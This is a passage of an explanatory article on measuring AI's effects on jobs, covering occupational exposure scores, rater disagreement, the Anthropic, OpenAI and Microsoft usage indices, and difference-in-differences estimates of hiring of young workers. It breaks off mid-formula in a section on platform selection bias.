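# How AI tools are changing employment, pay and tasks: the measured evidence

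## How AI tools can change jobs, and how exposure is scored

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text, code or images on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By early 2026, 43% of US workers and 36% of British workers reported using generative AI in their jobs, according to survey figures that Henseke, Davies and colleagues cite in the current version of *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025).

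Nobody keeps a register of who uses AI for which tasks and what happens to their jobs afterwards. Economists studying its effects on hiring, pay and the work itself therefore rely on partial records: AI companies' logs, payroll files, household surveys, job advertisements and questionnaires to employers. Most of these records contain no information about AI, so researchers need a way to decide which occupations it is likely to affect. They usually use an exposure score, a numerical estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it.

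### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Exposure scores rest on an idea that economists developed in the early 2000s to study computers, which is that a job is a bundle of tasks and a machine can rarely do all of them. The standard list of those tasks in the United States is O\*NET, a database that the Department of Labor sponsors. Its entries are short descriptions of concrete work, such as "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems" for computer systems engineers. An entry for casino cashiers covers cashing checks and processing credit card advances.

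A tool can take over a task, the way self-checkout machines took over scanning from cashiers. It can speed up a task that the worker still does. It can create new tasks and sometimes new occupations. It can also make the product cheaper, so that customers buy more and the employer needs more people for the tasks the tool does not cover. According to a review of AI and labour research from Brookings, a Washington think tank, new occupations added to employment after earlier waves of technology, particularly where inventions helped workers more than they replaced them. Studies of today's occupations cannot measure this effect, because jobs that do not exist yet have no payroll records.

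The task view also explains why a tool can raise pay in one job and lower it in another, depending largely on which tasks it takes over. If software handles an accountant's simpler tasks and leaves the ones that need judgement, demand for experienced accountants may grow and their pay may rise. If software lets people without the training do the expert tasks, more people can apply for the job, and pay may fall even while employment rises. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes both cases.

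AI has two opposing effects on demand for labour. Economists call them the displacement effect (machines do work that people did) and the productivity effect (lower costs raise output, which raises demand for labour). In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises output per worker under every assumption about how easily it replaces people, but wages rise only where the productivity effect is larger.

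### What demand does to the number of jobs

A stripped-down case makes the tug-of-war exact. Suppose labour is the only input, the wage stays put, and competition keeps the price equal to the cost of production. One worker makes A units of output, so each unit costs the wage divided by A. Customers respond to the price with an elasticity e: when the price falls by 1%, they buy roughly e% more. Sales then grow in proportion to A^e. But each worker now makes A units, so the number of workers needed is sales divided by A, which gives

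employment ∝ A^(e−1).

The same gain in productivity can raise or lower employment, depending on the price elasticity of demand, e. If output per worker rises by 20%, the price falls by a sixth. With e = 0.5, the quantity sold grows by about 9.5%, less than output per worker, so employment falls by about 8.7% (1.2^(−0.5) − 1 ≈ −0.087). With e = 1.5, the quantity sold grows by about 31%, and employment rises by about 9.5%. With e = 1, the quantity sold grows as much as output per worker, so employment doesn't change.

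A gain of 20% is a reasonable number to try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports gains of 15 to 30% on particular tasks in most workplace experiments, but the gain across a whole job is smaller.

The threshold of 1 holds only if people are the only input. In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI systems compete with workers for positions, and unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points even at an elasticity of 1.5. Job losses almost vanish only at elasticities of 4 and 8, where firms grow enough to absorb the AI systems into new positions. This is one model with its own assumptions, but the direction of the result makes sense, because less of the extra demand reaches people when machines can replace them more easily.

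A popular optimistic argument about AI and jobs rests on an 1865 observation by the economist William Stanley Jevons that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reported that one economist had applied this paradox to the professions. The argument may turn out to be right, but *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the paradox carries over to jobs only when buyers respond strongly to price and human skill remains hard to replace. Theory alone cannot show how far either condition holds for lawyers or accountants, so whether AI raises or lowers employment has to be measured in each occupation.

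### Building the score: from a task to beta

The most widely used exposure score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a team working mainly at OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O\*NET and asked of each one whether access to a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) would cut the time a person needs by at least half, with no loss of quality. Each task then gets a label:

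- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- E2, exposure with extra software: a chatbot alone cannot halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

The raters also used a label E3 for tasks that need image capabilities, which the analysis folds into E2. An E1 task counts 1, an E2 task counts one half, and an E0 task counts nothing. The occupation's score, beta, is the average over its tasks:

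beta = (share of E1 tasks) + 0.5 × (share of E2 tasks).

If a job has ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, its beta is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues also report a low score that counts only E1 tasks (here 0.3) and a high score that counts E2 tasks in full (here 0.7).

O\*NET marks some tasks as "core" and others as "supplemental", and in practice the core ones count double. With the exposure labels unchanged, beta rises to 8/13, or 0.62, if the three E1 tasks in the invented job are core and the rest are supplemental. It falls to 7/17, or 0.41, if those three are supplemental and the rest are core.

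A beta of 0.5 implies a smaller time saving than people assume when they misread it as "AI can do half of this job". Suppose each of the ten tasks takes an hour and AI halves the time for the exposed ones. With a chatbot alone, the three E1 tasks take 1.5 hours instead of 3, so the total falls from ten hours to 8.5 and output per hour rises by about 18%. If someone also builds the software for the four E2 tasks, the total falls to 6.5 hours and output per hour rises by about 54%. Neither figure shows whether the employer keeps the same staff, because beta doesn't distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. Several further steps lie between a high score and a lost job, and *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, reassignment of tasks and change in employment as separate stages.

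The paper is best known for the estimates it drew from these scores. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Two features of the method affect how far these estimates can be trusted.

Exposure scores depend partly on who rates the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues labelled some of the material themselves and hired annotators who had experience judging AI output, not experience in the occupations. They also gave a similar rubric to an early version of GPT-4. The people and the model agreed on 65.6% of labels for beta. They agreed on 80.8% for direct exposure, but mostly because few tasks receive that label. Two raters who each ticked 15% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between human and GPT-4 labels for direct exposure was only 0.22. Agreement improves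 when the labels are averaged over whole occupations, the level most studies use. The 2023 paper treats the human labels as its main result, but much of the later employment research used the GPT-4 labels.

The other is the half weight on E2. E2 stands for software that did not exist when the raters did their work, and there is no correct answer to how much credit such software deserves. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recalculated the 2023 scores with other weights. With no credit for E2, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. With half credit the number is 36.2 million, and with full credit 74.1 million. Henseke and colleagues looked for the weight that best fits what British workers report about their own AI use. For most of their raters it was lower, around a third, but the index predicted use about equally well with either weight.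 This suggests that the choice of weight may matter little for ranking occupations, though it greatly changes the count of exposed workers.

### Other scores and other raters

There are many exposure scores besides beta, and they differ mainly in who or what does the judging. Aguirre lists the main ones in *The Empirical Economics of AI*. Frey and Osborne (2017) labelled a sample of occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical classifier to label the rest. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock applied a rubric for how well each task suits machine learning. Webb matched the text of AI patents against O\*NET task descriptions. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) linked progress in applications such as image recognition to the human abilities that each occupation needs. Their score, usually called AIOE, predates ChatGPT.

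Newer scores mostly rely on AI models to rate tasks. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models judge each task after reading recent news and research about it. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by how far AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. A last group of scores replaces at least some of this judgement with data on how people use AI. *Working with AI* (2025) presents Microsoft's applicability score, which draws on conversations with its Copilot assistant. Anthropic's observed exposure combines beta with records of what people do with Claude.

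*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by Frank and colleagues in which a decade's worth of exposure scores correlated weakly and sometimes negatively, and no single score predicted unemployment risk well. However, the comparison mixes scores for quite different technologies. Scores for robots and chatbots should differ, since robot scores are high for warehouse jobs and chatbot scores for office jobs. Similarly, the index in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) correlates negatively with Webb's scores for robots and software and positively with his score for AI. Results vary less among scores aimed at recent AI. *AI and Jobs* (2025), by the US think tank the Economic Innovation Group, repeated its labour-market analyses with five exposure measures from four papers and got similar findings each time.

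The harder problem is that exposure scores depend on which AI model applies the rubric. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and identical tasks to three 2025 models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between models fell as low as 57%. In an example from the study given in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 places them much lower. The choice of model also affected results about jobs. In one analysis of US counties, the estimated effect went from significantly negative to insignificantly positive when a different model did the scoring.

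Henseke and colleagues ran a similar test with nine models on British data and reached a less critical conclusion. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model, a disagreement as large as any in the Northwestern study. The models agreed far more closely on rankings, with correlations between any two models of 0.74 to 0.92. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* also found strong agreement on rankings and disagreement on levels, as did *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), which compared AI raters with survey respondents.

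The form of the question may partly explain why Yin and her co-authors found that even rankings "barely correlate". The 2023 rubric makes a model pick one label per task, which loses a lot of information about borderline tasks, which are common. Henseke's team instead asked for probabilities over all the labels. When they gave the original single-label rubric to one of their own models, the resulting ranking agreed with that model's probability ratings at only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two different models.

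To avoid relying on the level of the scores, researchers rank occupations from least to most exposed and divide them into five groups, called exposure quintiles. The top quintile is the most exposed fifth, whatever its scores. This protects a study against a rater who scores every occupation too high or too low. It does not help if all the raters share a mistake about the order, which is quite possible because AI models learn from much of the same text, including articles about which jobs AI will change.

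Another problem is that employment studies published in 2026 still rely on the 2023 scores, which describe a chatbot from early 2023. When Mouchel and colleagues re-rated the tasks for a current system that can browse the web and work in office software, the scores of some occupations changed a lot. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Court reporters, who had scored 0.96, dropped to 0.21, and the score for general pediatricians shrank from 0.48 to 0.05. (These figures come from the version of their index that they tuned to match Claude usage, so they lean towards the work that Claude's users do.) The overall ranking of occupations still resembled the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The old scores are therefore probably still adequate for a study that compares broad quintiles, but not for a study of paralegals.

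### Exposure and use

Exposure scores, which estimate what AI could do, are a poor guide to how people are using it in some large occupations. Brookings describes a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, that ranks occupations by both exposure and current use. Several clerical and office administration jobs rank high on exposure but low on use. Analysts may therefore reach different conclusions from the same employment data, depending on which ranking they use to identify the most affected workers.

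Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a wide gap between potential and observed exposure even in computer and mathematical occupations, where use is heaviest. AI could speed up 94% of the tasks in these occupations according to beta, but Anthropic's measure of observed exposure covers 33%. The same kind of gap appears in authorizing drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies. This task is fully exposed under beta, and a language model surely could speed up the paperwork, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Law, liability and the pharmacy's existing software may all prevent this use, or the work may happen in another product that Anthropic cannot see.

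Chandar (2025) takes a more favourable view in *AI and Labor Markets*, pointing out that the 2023 scores correlate very highly with how people used Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, so the raters largely guessed right. The correlation with Anthropic's occupation-level measure is lower. Mouchel and colleagues put it at 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variation between occupations unexplained. Even this somewhat overstates the agreement, because Anthropic counts a task only if beta already rates it as feasible. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a measure combining usage data with feasibility ratings in this way is not independent evidence of how many people have adopted AI.

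Both kinds of score are useful for research on employment. Exposure scores cover every occupation and do not depend on who subscribes to which chatbot, while usage scores measure something closer to what could change a job. But Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* is right to call exposure scores "conjecture" rather than measurement. They become evidence only when compared with what happened to jobs.

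### From a score to an estimate

Employment in an occupation changes through hiring and separations. The hiring rate is the number of people who start a job in a month divided by the number employed. The separation rate is the number who quit, retire or lose their job in a month, divided by the same base. A company with 1,000 staff and hiring and separation rates of 3% gains and loses thirty people each month, so its size stays constant. If it cuts its hiring rate to 2.5% and lays nobody off, it has about 942 staff a year later. The people affected are applicants it would otherwise have hired. In the low-elasticity runs of *Displacement Is Endogenous*, reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 lost human jobs per run and layoffs for 8.6. This is why payroll studies look closely at workers in their early twenties.

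Employment also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as interest rates or a recession. To remove these effects, researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the exposed group and subtracts the change in a less exposed group over the same period.

| Group of occupations | Jobs in 2022 | Jobs in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quintile | 200,000 | 204,000 | +2% |
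| Least exposed quintile | 300,000 | 318,000 | +6% |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −4 percentage points |

The exposed occupations gained 4,000 jobs but fell four points behind the comparison group, which is a relative decline. Press reports often drop the word "relative", so readers think the exposed group lost jobs. In a recession, both groups may shrink by the same amount, and the method then returns zero even though both lost jobs.

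The method can show zero effect even when AI has raised unemployment. Anthropic, which applied the method to unemployment, says that if unemployment rose in parallel for all workers, its analysis would not attribute the rise to AI. The method works only if AI doesn't affect the comparison group. If displaced office workers take jobs in the least exposed occupations, they enlarge the comparison group, and the method overstates the harm.

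The comparison also assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Nobody can check this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups grew at the same rate beforehand. A gap that was already opening or closing before the event is called a pre-trend. Suppose that in the invented example the most exposed quintile had grown by 3% between 2019 and 2022 and the least exposed by 7%. The four-point gap after ChatGPT would then look like a continuation of the earlier trend. If the earlier gap had been one point, an analyst might attribute the other three to something new, assuming the old trend would have continued unchanged.

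Henseke and colleagues found that in Britain after 2022, pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to pay in less exposed ones. Pay in an occupation three quarters of the way up the exposure ranking fell by about 2% relative to pay in one a quarter of the way up. The estimate was negative for all nine AI raters, so the choice of rater does not explain the decline. But the decline began before ChatGPT came out, and Henseke and colleagues do not claim to have found an effect of generative AI.

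## What AI companies' usage records show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft publish summaries of what people ask their AI products to do. The most detailed is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and data files on the use of Claude that began in early 2025. Anthropic sorts conversations by task using the O\*NET list, which the main exposure scores are also based on, so economists can compare what AI could do in an occupation with what people already use it for.

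### How a conversation becomes a statistic

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a conversation with Claude becomes a data point, such as one in which someone asks for a fix to a broken Python script and returns twice with new error messages. The study used one million conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans from 16 to 23 December 2024 and excluded business customers.

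A small Claude model first classifies each conversation by whether it could involve an occupational task. About 23% of the conversations that passed this filter were not work, though most of those still resembled somebody's job. For example, a person planning their own meals is counted under dietitians.

Claude then matches the conversation to a single task. O\*NET has nearly 20,000 tasks, too many for one prompt, so the researchers arranged them in a tree with 12 broad headings, 474 narrower ones and the individual tasks at the bottom. Claude picks a broad heading, then a narrower one, then a task. It would probably match the conversation about the broken script to a task about correcting errors in software.

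Researchers see only totals. An Anthropic tool called Clio sorts the conversations, and the index drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. *Clio* (2024), the paper on the tool, lists a remaining risk that personal details could get through if several safeguards fail together.

The next step is to add up the task counts for each occupation. When several occupations share a task, its count is split equally among them. If 1,200 conversations match a task shared by three occupations, each occupation gets 400, even if programmers started all 1,200. The totals therefore reflect AI use for an occupation's tasks, regardless of who the users are.

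Finally, Claude labels how the person worked with it as one of five patterns. Two count as automation use: "directive", where the person hands over a task and takes the result, and "feedback loop", where the person mainly reports what happened, such as an error message. The other three count as augmentation use: refining a draft together, asking for an explanation, and having Claude check the person's own work. The conversation about the script is a feedback loop, so it counts as automation use even though the person wrote three messages. In the first sample, 43% of conversations were automation use and 57% augmentation use.

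The automation and augmentation labels describe only the conversation with Claude, so they don't measure whether anyone needs fewer workers. If someone takes a finished draft from Claude and rewrites it in Word, the conversation looks like automation, which is why Handa and colleagues suspect that the true share of augmentation is higher. But if a small firm asks Claude to explain a tax rule instead of paying an adviser, the conversation counts as augmentation even though the adviser has lost work.

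Handa and colleagues checked the sorting of 150 conversations by hand. They accepted the broad heading in 95% of cases, the individual task in 86%, and the collaboration label in 91%. With only 150 examples, the true rate for tasks could be anywhere from about 80% to 91%. They also ran a harder test, grouping similar conversations first and then matching whole groups to tasks. The two methods agreed closely on broad occupational categories (a correlation of at least 0.95), less well on single occupations (0.70 at worst) and poorly on single tasks (0.47 at worst). This is partly because O\*NET contains near-duplicates, including two separate entries on diagnosing faults in computer systems. The index is therefore good evidence that Claude's users do a lot of computer work, but weak evidence about any one task.

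### Measures added in 2026

A task label does not distinguish a one-line bug fix from a rewrite of a whole program. To capture such differences, Anthropic (2026), in a January report called *Economic primitives*, added five groups of measures. Claude reads each transcript and answers fixed questions about it:

- Complexity: how long a competent person would need without AI, how long the work took with it, and whether the conversation contains several tasks.
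- Skills: whether the user could have done the task alone, and how many years of education a reader needs to understand the prompt and the reply.
- Purpose: work, coursework or personal use.
- Autonomy: how far the user leaves decisions to Claude, from 1 to 5.
- Success: whether Claude completed the task.

Autonomy is different from automation. A request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation because the person hands over the whole job, but it scores low on autonomy because Claude has little to decide.

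Claude estimated that software requests would take a professional about 3.3 hours without AI, and requests about managing everyday life about 1.8 hours. It judged 61% of the software conversations successful and 78% of the everyday ones. Claude was assessing its own work from transcripts, so its judgements miss errors that users discovered later. Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and treats the measures as right in direction but not exact.

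*Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was still about 3 points when users were compared on the same narrow task. People may get better with practice, but those who got poor results may also have left, and the data include only users who stayed.

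In June 2026 Anthropic added a label for what each conversation produces, with more than 30 categories. About 93% of conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, had an identifiable output. The most common were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Among work conversations, documents and reports were the most common, at 20%, and email drafts made up 7%.

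The June report also replaced one-week samples with continuous ones that show use by the hour. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The first report's sample came from the week before Christmas, and the February 2026 sample fell during student holidays in some countries, so small changes between releases may reflect when the samples were taken.

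### How the mix of tasks has moved

Software work has been the largest use from the start. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 37% of Claude conversations in the first sample, 40% at the peak in March 2025, 34% in November 2025 and 35% in February 2026. These occupations employ about 4% of US workers.

The ten most common tasks on Claude's chat product fell from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. Over the same three months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while work stayed at about 46%. Anthropic values each task at the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it. The average value of tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90 as more people asked about sports results and the weather.

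In the first sample, 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks in the records, and only 4% had three quarters or more. The share with at least a quarter had reached 49% by November 2025 and barely changed in February. This share is cumulative, so a task that appeared in one sample stays in the count, and the share can rise without any growth in use.

A task's share of conversations can also differ from its share of working time. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions, but Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

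The automation share has attracted more attention than any other number in the index, and it has moved both ways:

| Sample of Claude chat | Automation use | Augmentation use |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

The remaining conversations fit neither label. In February 2026 augmentation rose slightly again. I would not base a forecast on a shift of four or five points, partly because Anthropic switched to a newer Claude model for the labelling between August and November. It says such switches usually have modest effects, but the shift is modest too. The August figures alone could reasonably have suggested that people were starting to hand their work over, and Anthropic still thinks the longer trend points towards automation.

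Companies that build Claude into their own software send requests through an API, an interface for programs instead of people. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of this traffic in August was automation use, compared with about half of chat. In November, automation's share of API traffic was still about three quarters. Fixing software errors was the largest single task, at one in ten records, and office and administrative work, such as sorting emails and processing invoices, had grown by 3 percentage points to 13%. By February 2026, automated sales outreach, such as researching leads and drafting cold emails, had at least doubled its share of records, as had automated work that monitors markets and proposes trades.

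Yet the automation share of API traffic "decreased sharply" in the same February sample. A likely reason is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by then supplied a large part of the API records. It splits one piece of coding work into many small calls, and the index labels each call as a separate task. The API figures can therefore change a lot because of how one product works, even if other businesses use AI as before.

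### Chat and Claude Code

Coding has been moving from chat to Claude Code, which also matters for the chat figures. If the work people most want to delegate moves to Claude Code, their remaining chats will look more collaborative than their use of AI as a whole.

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that autonomy, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of output, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. Claude Code sessions also use Anthropic's strongest models far more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet, the mid-range model.

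Blog posts and articles show the difference more clearly than the figure of a third of a point does. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces one takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while in Claude Code the median session contains one human prompt. The requests are similar, so the product seems to shape how people work, although people who want to delegate may also choose the product that makes it easy. The count doesn't include any editing the writer does afterwards.

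People use Claude Code for much more than writing code. In another June 2026 study, Anthropic classified sessions by what the user was trying to achieve and found that 17% were for operating software, 14% for planning or exploring, and 13% for producing analysis or prose. This classification has a stronger check than most in the index because Anthropic compared the labels with automatic logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code.

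In Anthropic's June findings, conversations matching the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computing as those matching the worst-paid third. Claude wrote about 1.3 times as much per turn, and users took about 1.5 times as many turns. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that AI assists people in high-value work rather than replaces them, since they stay involved. That is a fair interpretation of the conversations, but a firm could still have one very involved employee doing the work that three did before.

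### What OpenAI and Microsoft publish

OpenAI's data show a very different pattern of use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), compiled by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David Deming and colleagues, covers a sample of messages sent on free and paid individual plans from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI excludes company accounts and its coding agent, Codex, and says the data probably understate business and technical use.

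Within those limits, work's share of ChatGPT requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). The number of work requests almost certainly still rose, because that only required total use to grow by more than about 60%. Axios reported in *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) that work's share fell steadily for at least the first year and a half.

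The two companies' records differ most on coding. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that coding help has fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests, while practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1%. The gap with Claude remains when the data is limited to work. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that computer tasks have fallen to 6.7% of US work use, while making decisions is the largest category at 21.6%.

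| | Claude chat | ChatGPT, individual plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversation | Message |
| Share for work | About 46% (February 2026) | 32.2% (September 2026) |
| Share for software | 35%, all computer and mathematical tasks | 4.6%, coding help |
| List of activities | Nearly 20,000 O\*NET tasks | 165 broader work activities |
| Labels for style of use | Automation, augmentation | Asking, doing, expressing |

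Some of the gap in the software row arises because Anthropic's category includes system administration and troubleshooting, and some because OpenAI leaves out programmers' work in Codex. But a sevenfold difference is too large for definitions alone to explain, and much of it must reflect who uses each product. An economist who used ChatGPT records would therefore estimate that AI affects programmers less than one who used Claude's.

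OpenAI's and Anthropic's labels for style of use measure different things, so they do not conflict. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" (producing something or completing a task) at work as outside it. This is little evidence of automation, because someone who spends 13 rounds refining a blog post is "doing" in OpenAI's terms and augmenting in Anthropic's.

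Researchers can now compare the companies more closely, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) came with data on those 165 activities for nearly 100 countries. The activities belong to the O\*NET system, so in principle anyone can group Anthropic's tasks into the same activities.

Microsoft defines work more broadly than Anthropic does. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a Microsoft Research study, sorts use into categories such as paid work and schooling. Its classifier instructions count job hunting as work, along with personal websites and game development that could raise someone's earnings. Anthropic's classifier could easily label the same hobby projects personal. Work shares from different companies therefore can't be compared to within a few percentage points, even before accounting for differences in their users. Both companies find that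 people in poorer countries use AI more for school, while people in richer countries use it more for leisure.

### From usage to observed exposure

These figures don't measure what happens to jobs. A March 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, connects records of Claude usage to US employment data. It is the source of observed exposure, the measure that combines beta with usage data.

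They start with the O\*NET tasks of about 800 occupations and use beta to determine which ones are feasible for a language model. A feasible task counts as covered if it also appears often enough in work-related Claude use in the August and November 2025 samples. A task gets full weight for fully automated use and half weight for augmentation use. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

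In an invented job of 40 hours a week, 16 hours go to a task that people automate with Claude and 12 to a task they do together with Claude. Another 8 hours go to a task that a chatbot could speed up but that never appears in the usage records, and the last 4 to a task that no chatbot could speed up. Observed exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Beta with the same time weights would be 0.9.

Real occupations show the same gap. In computer and mathematical work, beta is 94% but observed exposure is 33%. In office and administrative work, beta is 90%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, whose tasks increasingly appear in API traffic. Data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers score zero, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. A zero means that their tasks fell below the minimum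 count, so a few of them may well use Claude.

The score measures how much of a job AI has reached, so a score of 75% for programmers does not mean that Claude does three quarters of their work. Once a task passes the threshold, it counts as covered, whether a tenth of programmers use AI for it or all of them do. The score also depends on the task-level matching, the weakest part of the index. Massenkoff and McCrory partly deal with this by spreading counts across tasks with very similar wording. They also tried other choices at many steps, such as how much extra weight to give automation, and the ranking of occupations hardly changed.

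Massenkoff and McCrory first compare the scores with the job projections that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth is 0.6 points lower. At that rate, an occupation like programming would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with no exposure. Beta alone has no such relationship with the projections, which suggests that usage data add information. The support is modest, though, because the projections are forecasts by analysts who may have taken AI into account, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that past government projections added little to a simple extension of earlier trends.

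### Unemployment and hiring of young workers

To measure actual outcomes, the researchers used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly US household survey behind the unemployment rate. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no exposure. The exposed workers earn 47% more on average, are 16 percentage points more likely to be women, and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed, who more often work in person. Since then, the two groups' unemployment rates have moved largely together, and the change in the gap after ChatGPT's release is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

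Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a difference in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. A white-collar version of the Great Recession, which would double unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, would show up clearly. But a rise of less than 1 point could go unnoticed, and with roughly 160 million people in work in the United States, 1 point of the exposed quarter is about 400,000 people. The result held when they moved the cutoff for "exposed" anywhere from the median to the 95th percentile, when they looked only at workers aged 22 to 25, and when they used claims for unemployment benefits instead of the survey.

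Unemployment data are a poor measure of how people fare at the start of their careers. The survey records no previous occupation for a graduate who has never held a job, and a graduate who stops looking for work and returns to university is no longer counted as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore followed the same respondents from month to month and counted how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job, grouped by how exposed that job was to AI.

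Each month, about 2% of young workers started a job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, relative to the comparison group. This difference is only just statistically significant. No such decline appeared among workers over 25.

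Anthropic corrected the paper's chart of job starts on 8 March 2026 because the labels for the two groups were swapped, TechInformed reported. People who read the paper before then may remember the opposite result.

The 14% figure deserves some weight because the focus on ages 22 to 25 came from earlier payroll research, not from a search through age groups for an effect. But it is a survey estimate of borderline statistical significance, and respondents often misreport job changes. The young people missing from exposed occupations may also have stayed in their existing jobs, found work elsewhere or gone back to studying.

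## Why usage records do not describe the whole workforce

The 14% estimate depends on a ranking of occupations that comes partly from one company's customer records. People who use Claude are not a cross-section of the workforce, and neither are people who use ChatGPT or Copilot. Economists call the resulting distortion platform selection. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) examined how much it can change an estimate of AI's effect on employment.

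### The representation ratio

Yin and Ogut calculate a representation ratio by dividing an occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of employment. A ratio of 1 means that the occupation is as common on the platform as in the workforce. By their count, computer and mathematical tasks made up 32% of Claude chat in February 2026 (Anthropic's own figure is 35%). Computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of US employment, so their ratio is about 9.4. Food preparation and serving has 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, a ratio of about 0.08, so computer work produced almost 120 times as many conversations per job.

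The last column of this table comes from a survey that asked workers in December 2024 whether they used generative AI at work.

| Occupations | Share of employment | Share of Claude chat | Representation ratio | Workers who report using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32% | 9.4 | 48% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 34% |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 19% |
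| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 12% (all personal services) |

The gap in conversations partly reflects a real difference in use, since computer workers were about four times as likely as service workers to say they used AI. They probably also use it more often. But managers reported nearly as much use as computer workers, and the managers' ratio is only 0.6. The ratio therefore depends on who uses Claude, how often they use it, and which occupation the classifier assigns their conversations to.

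### How a skewed score changes an estimate

Suppose a researcher wants to know b, the change in employment when an occupation's real exposure to AI rises by one unit. Nobody can observe real exposure, so the researcher uses a score from usage records instead. Yin and Ogut show that with enough data the estimate settles at

estimate = b × L × K / (L² × K + 1).

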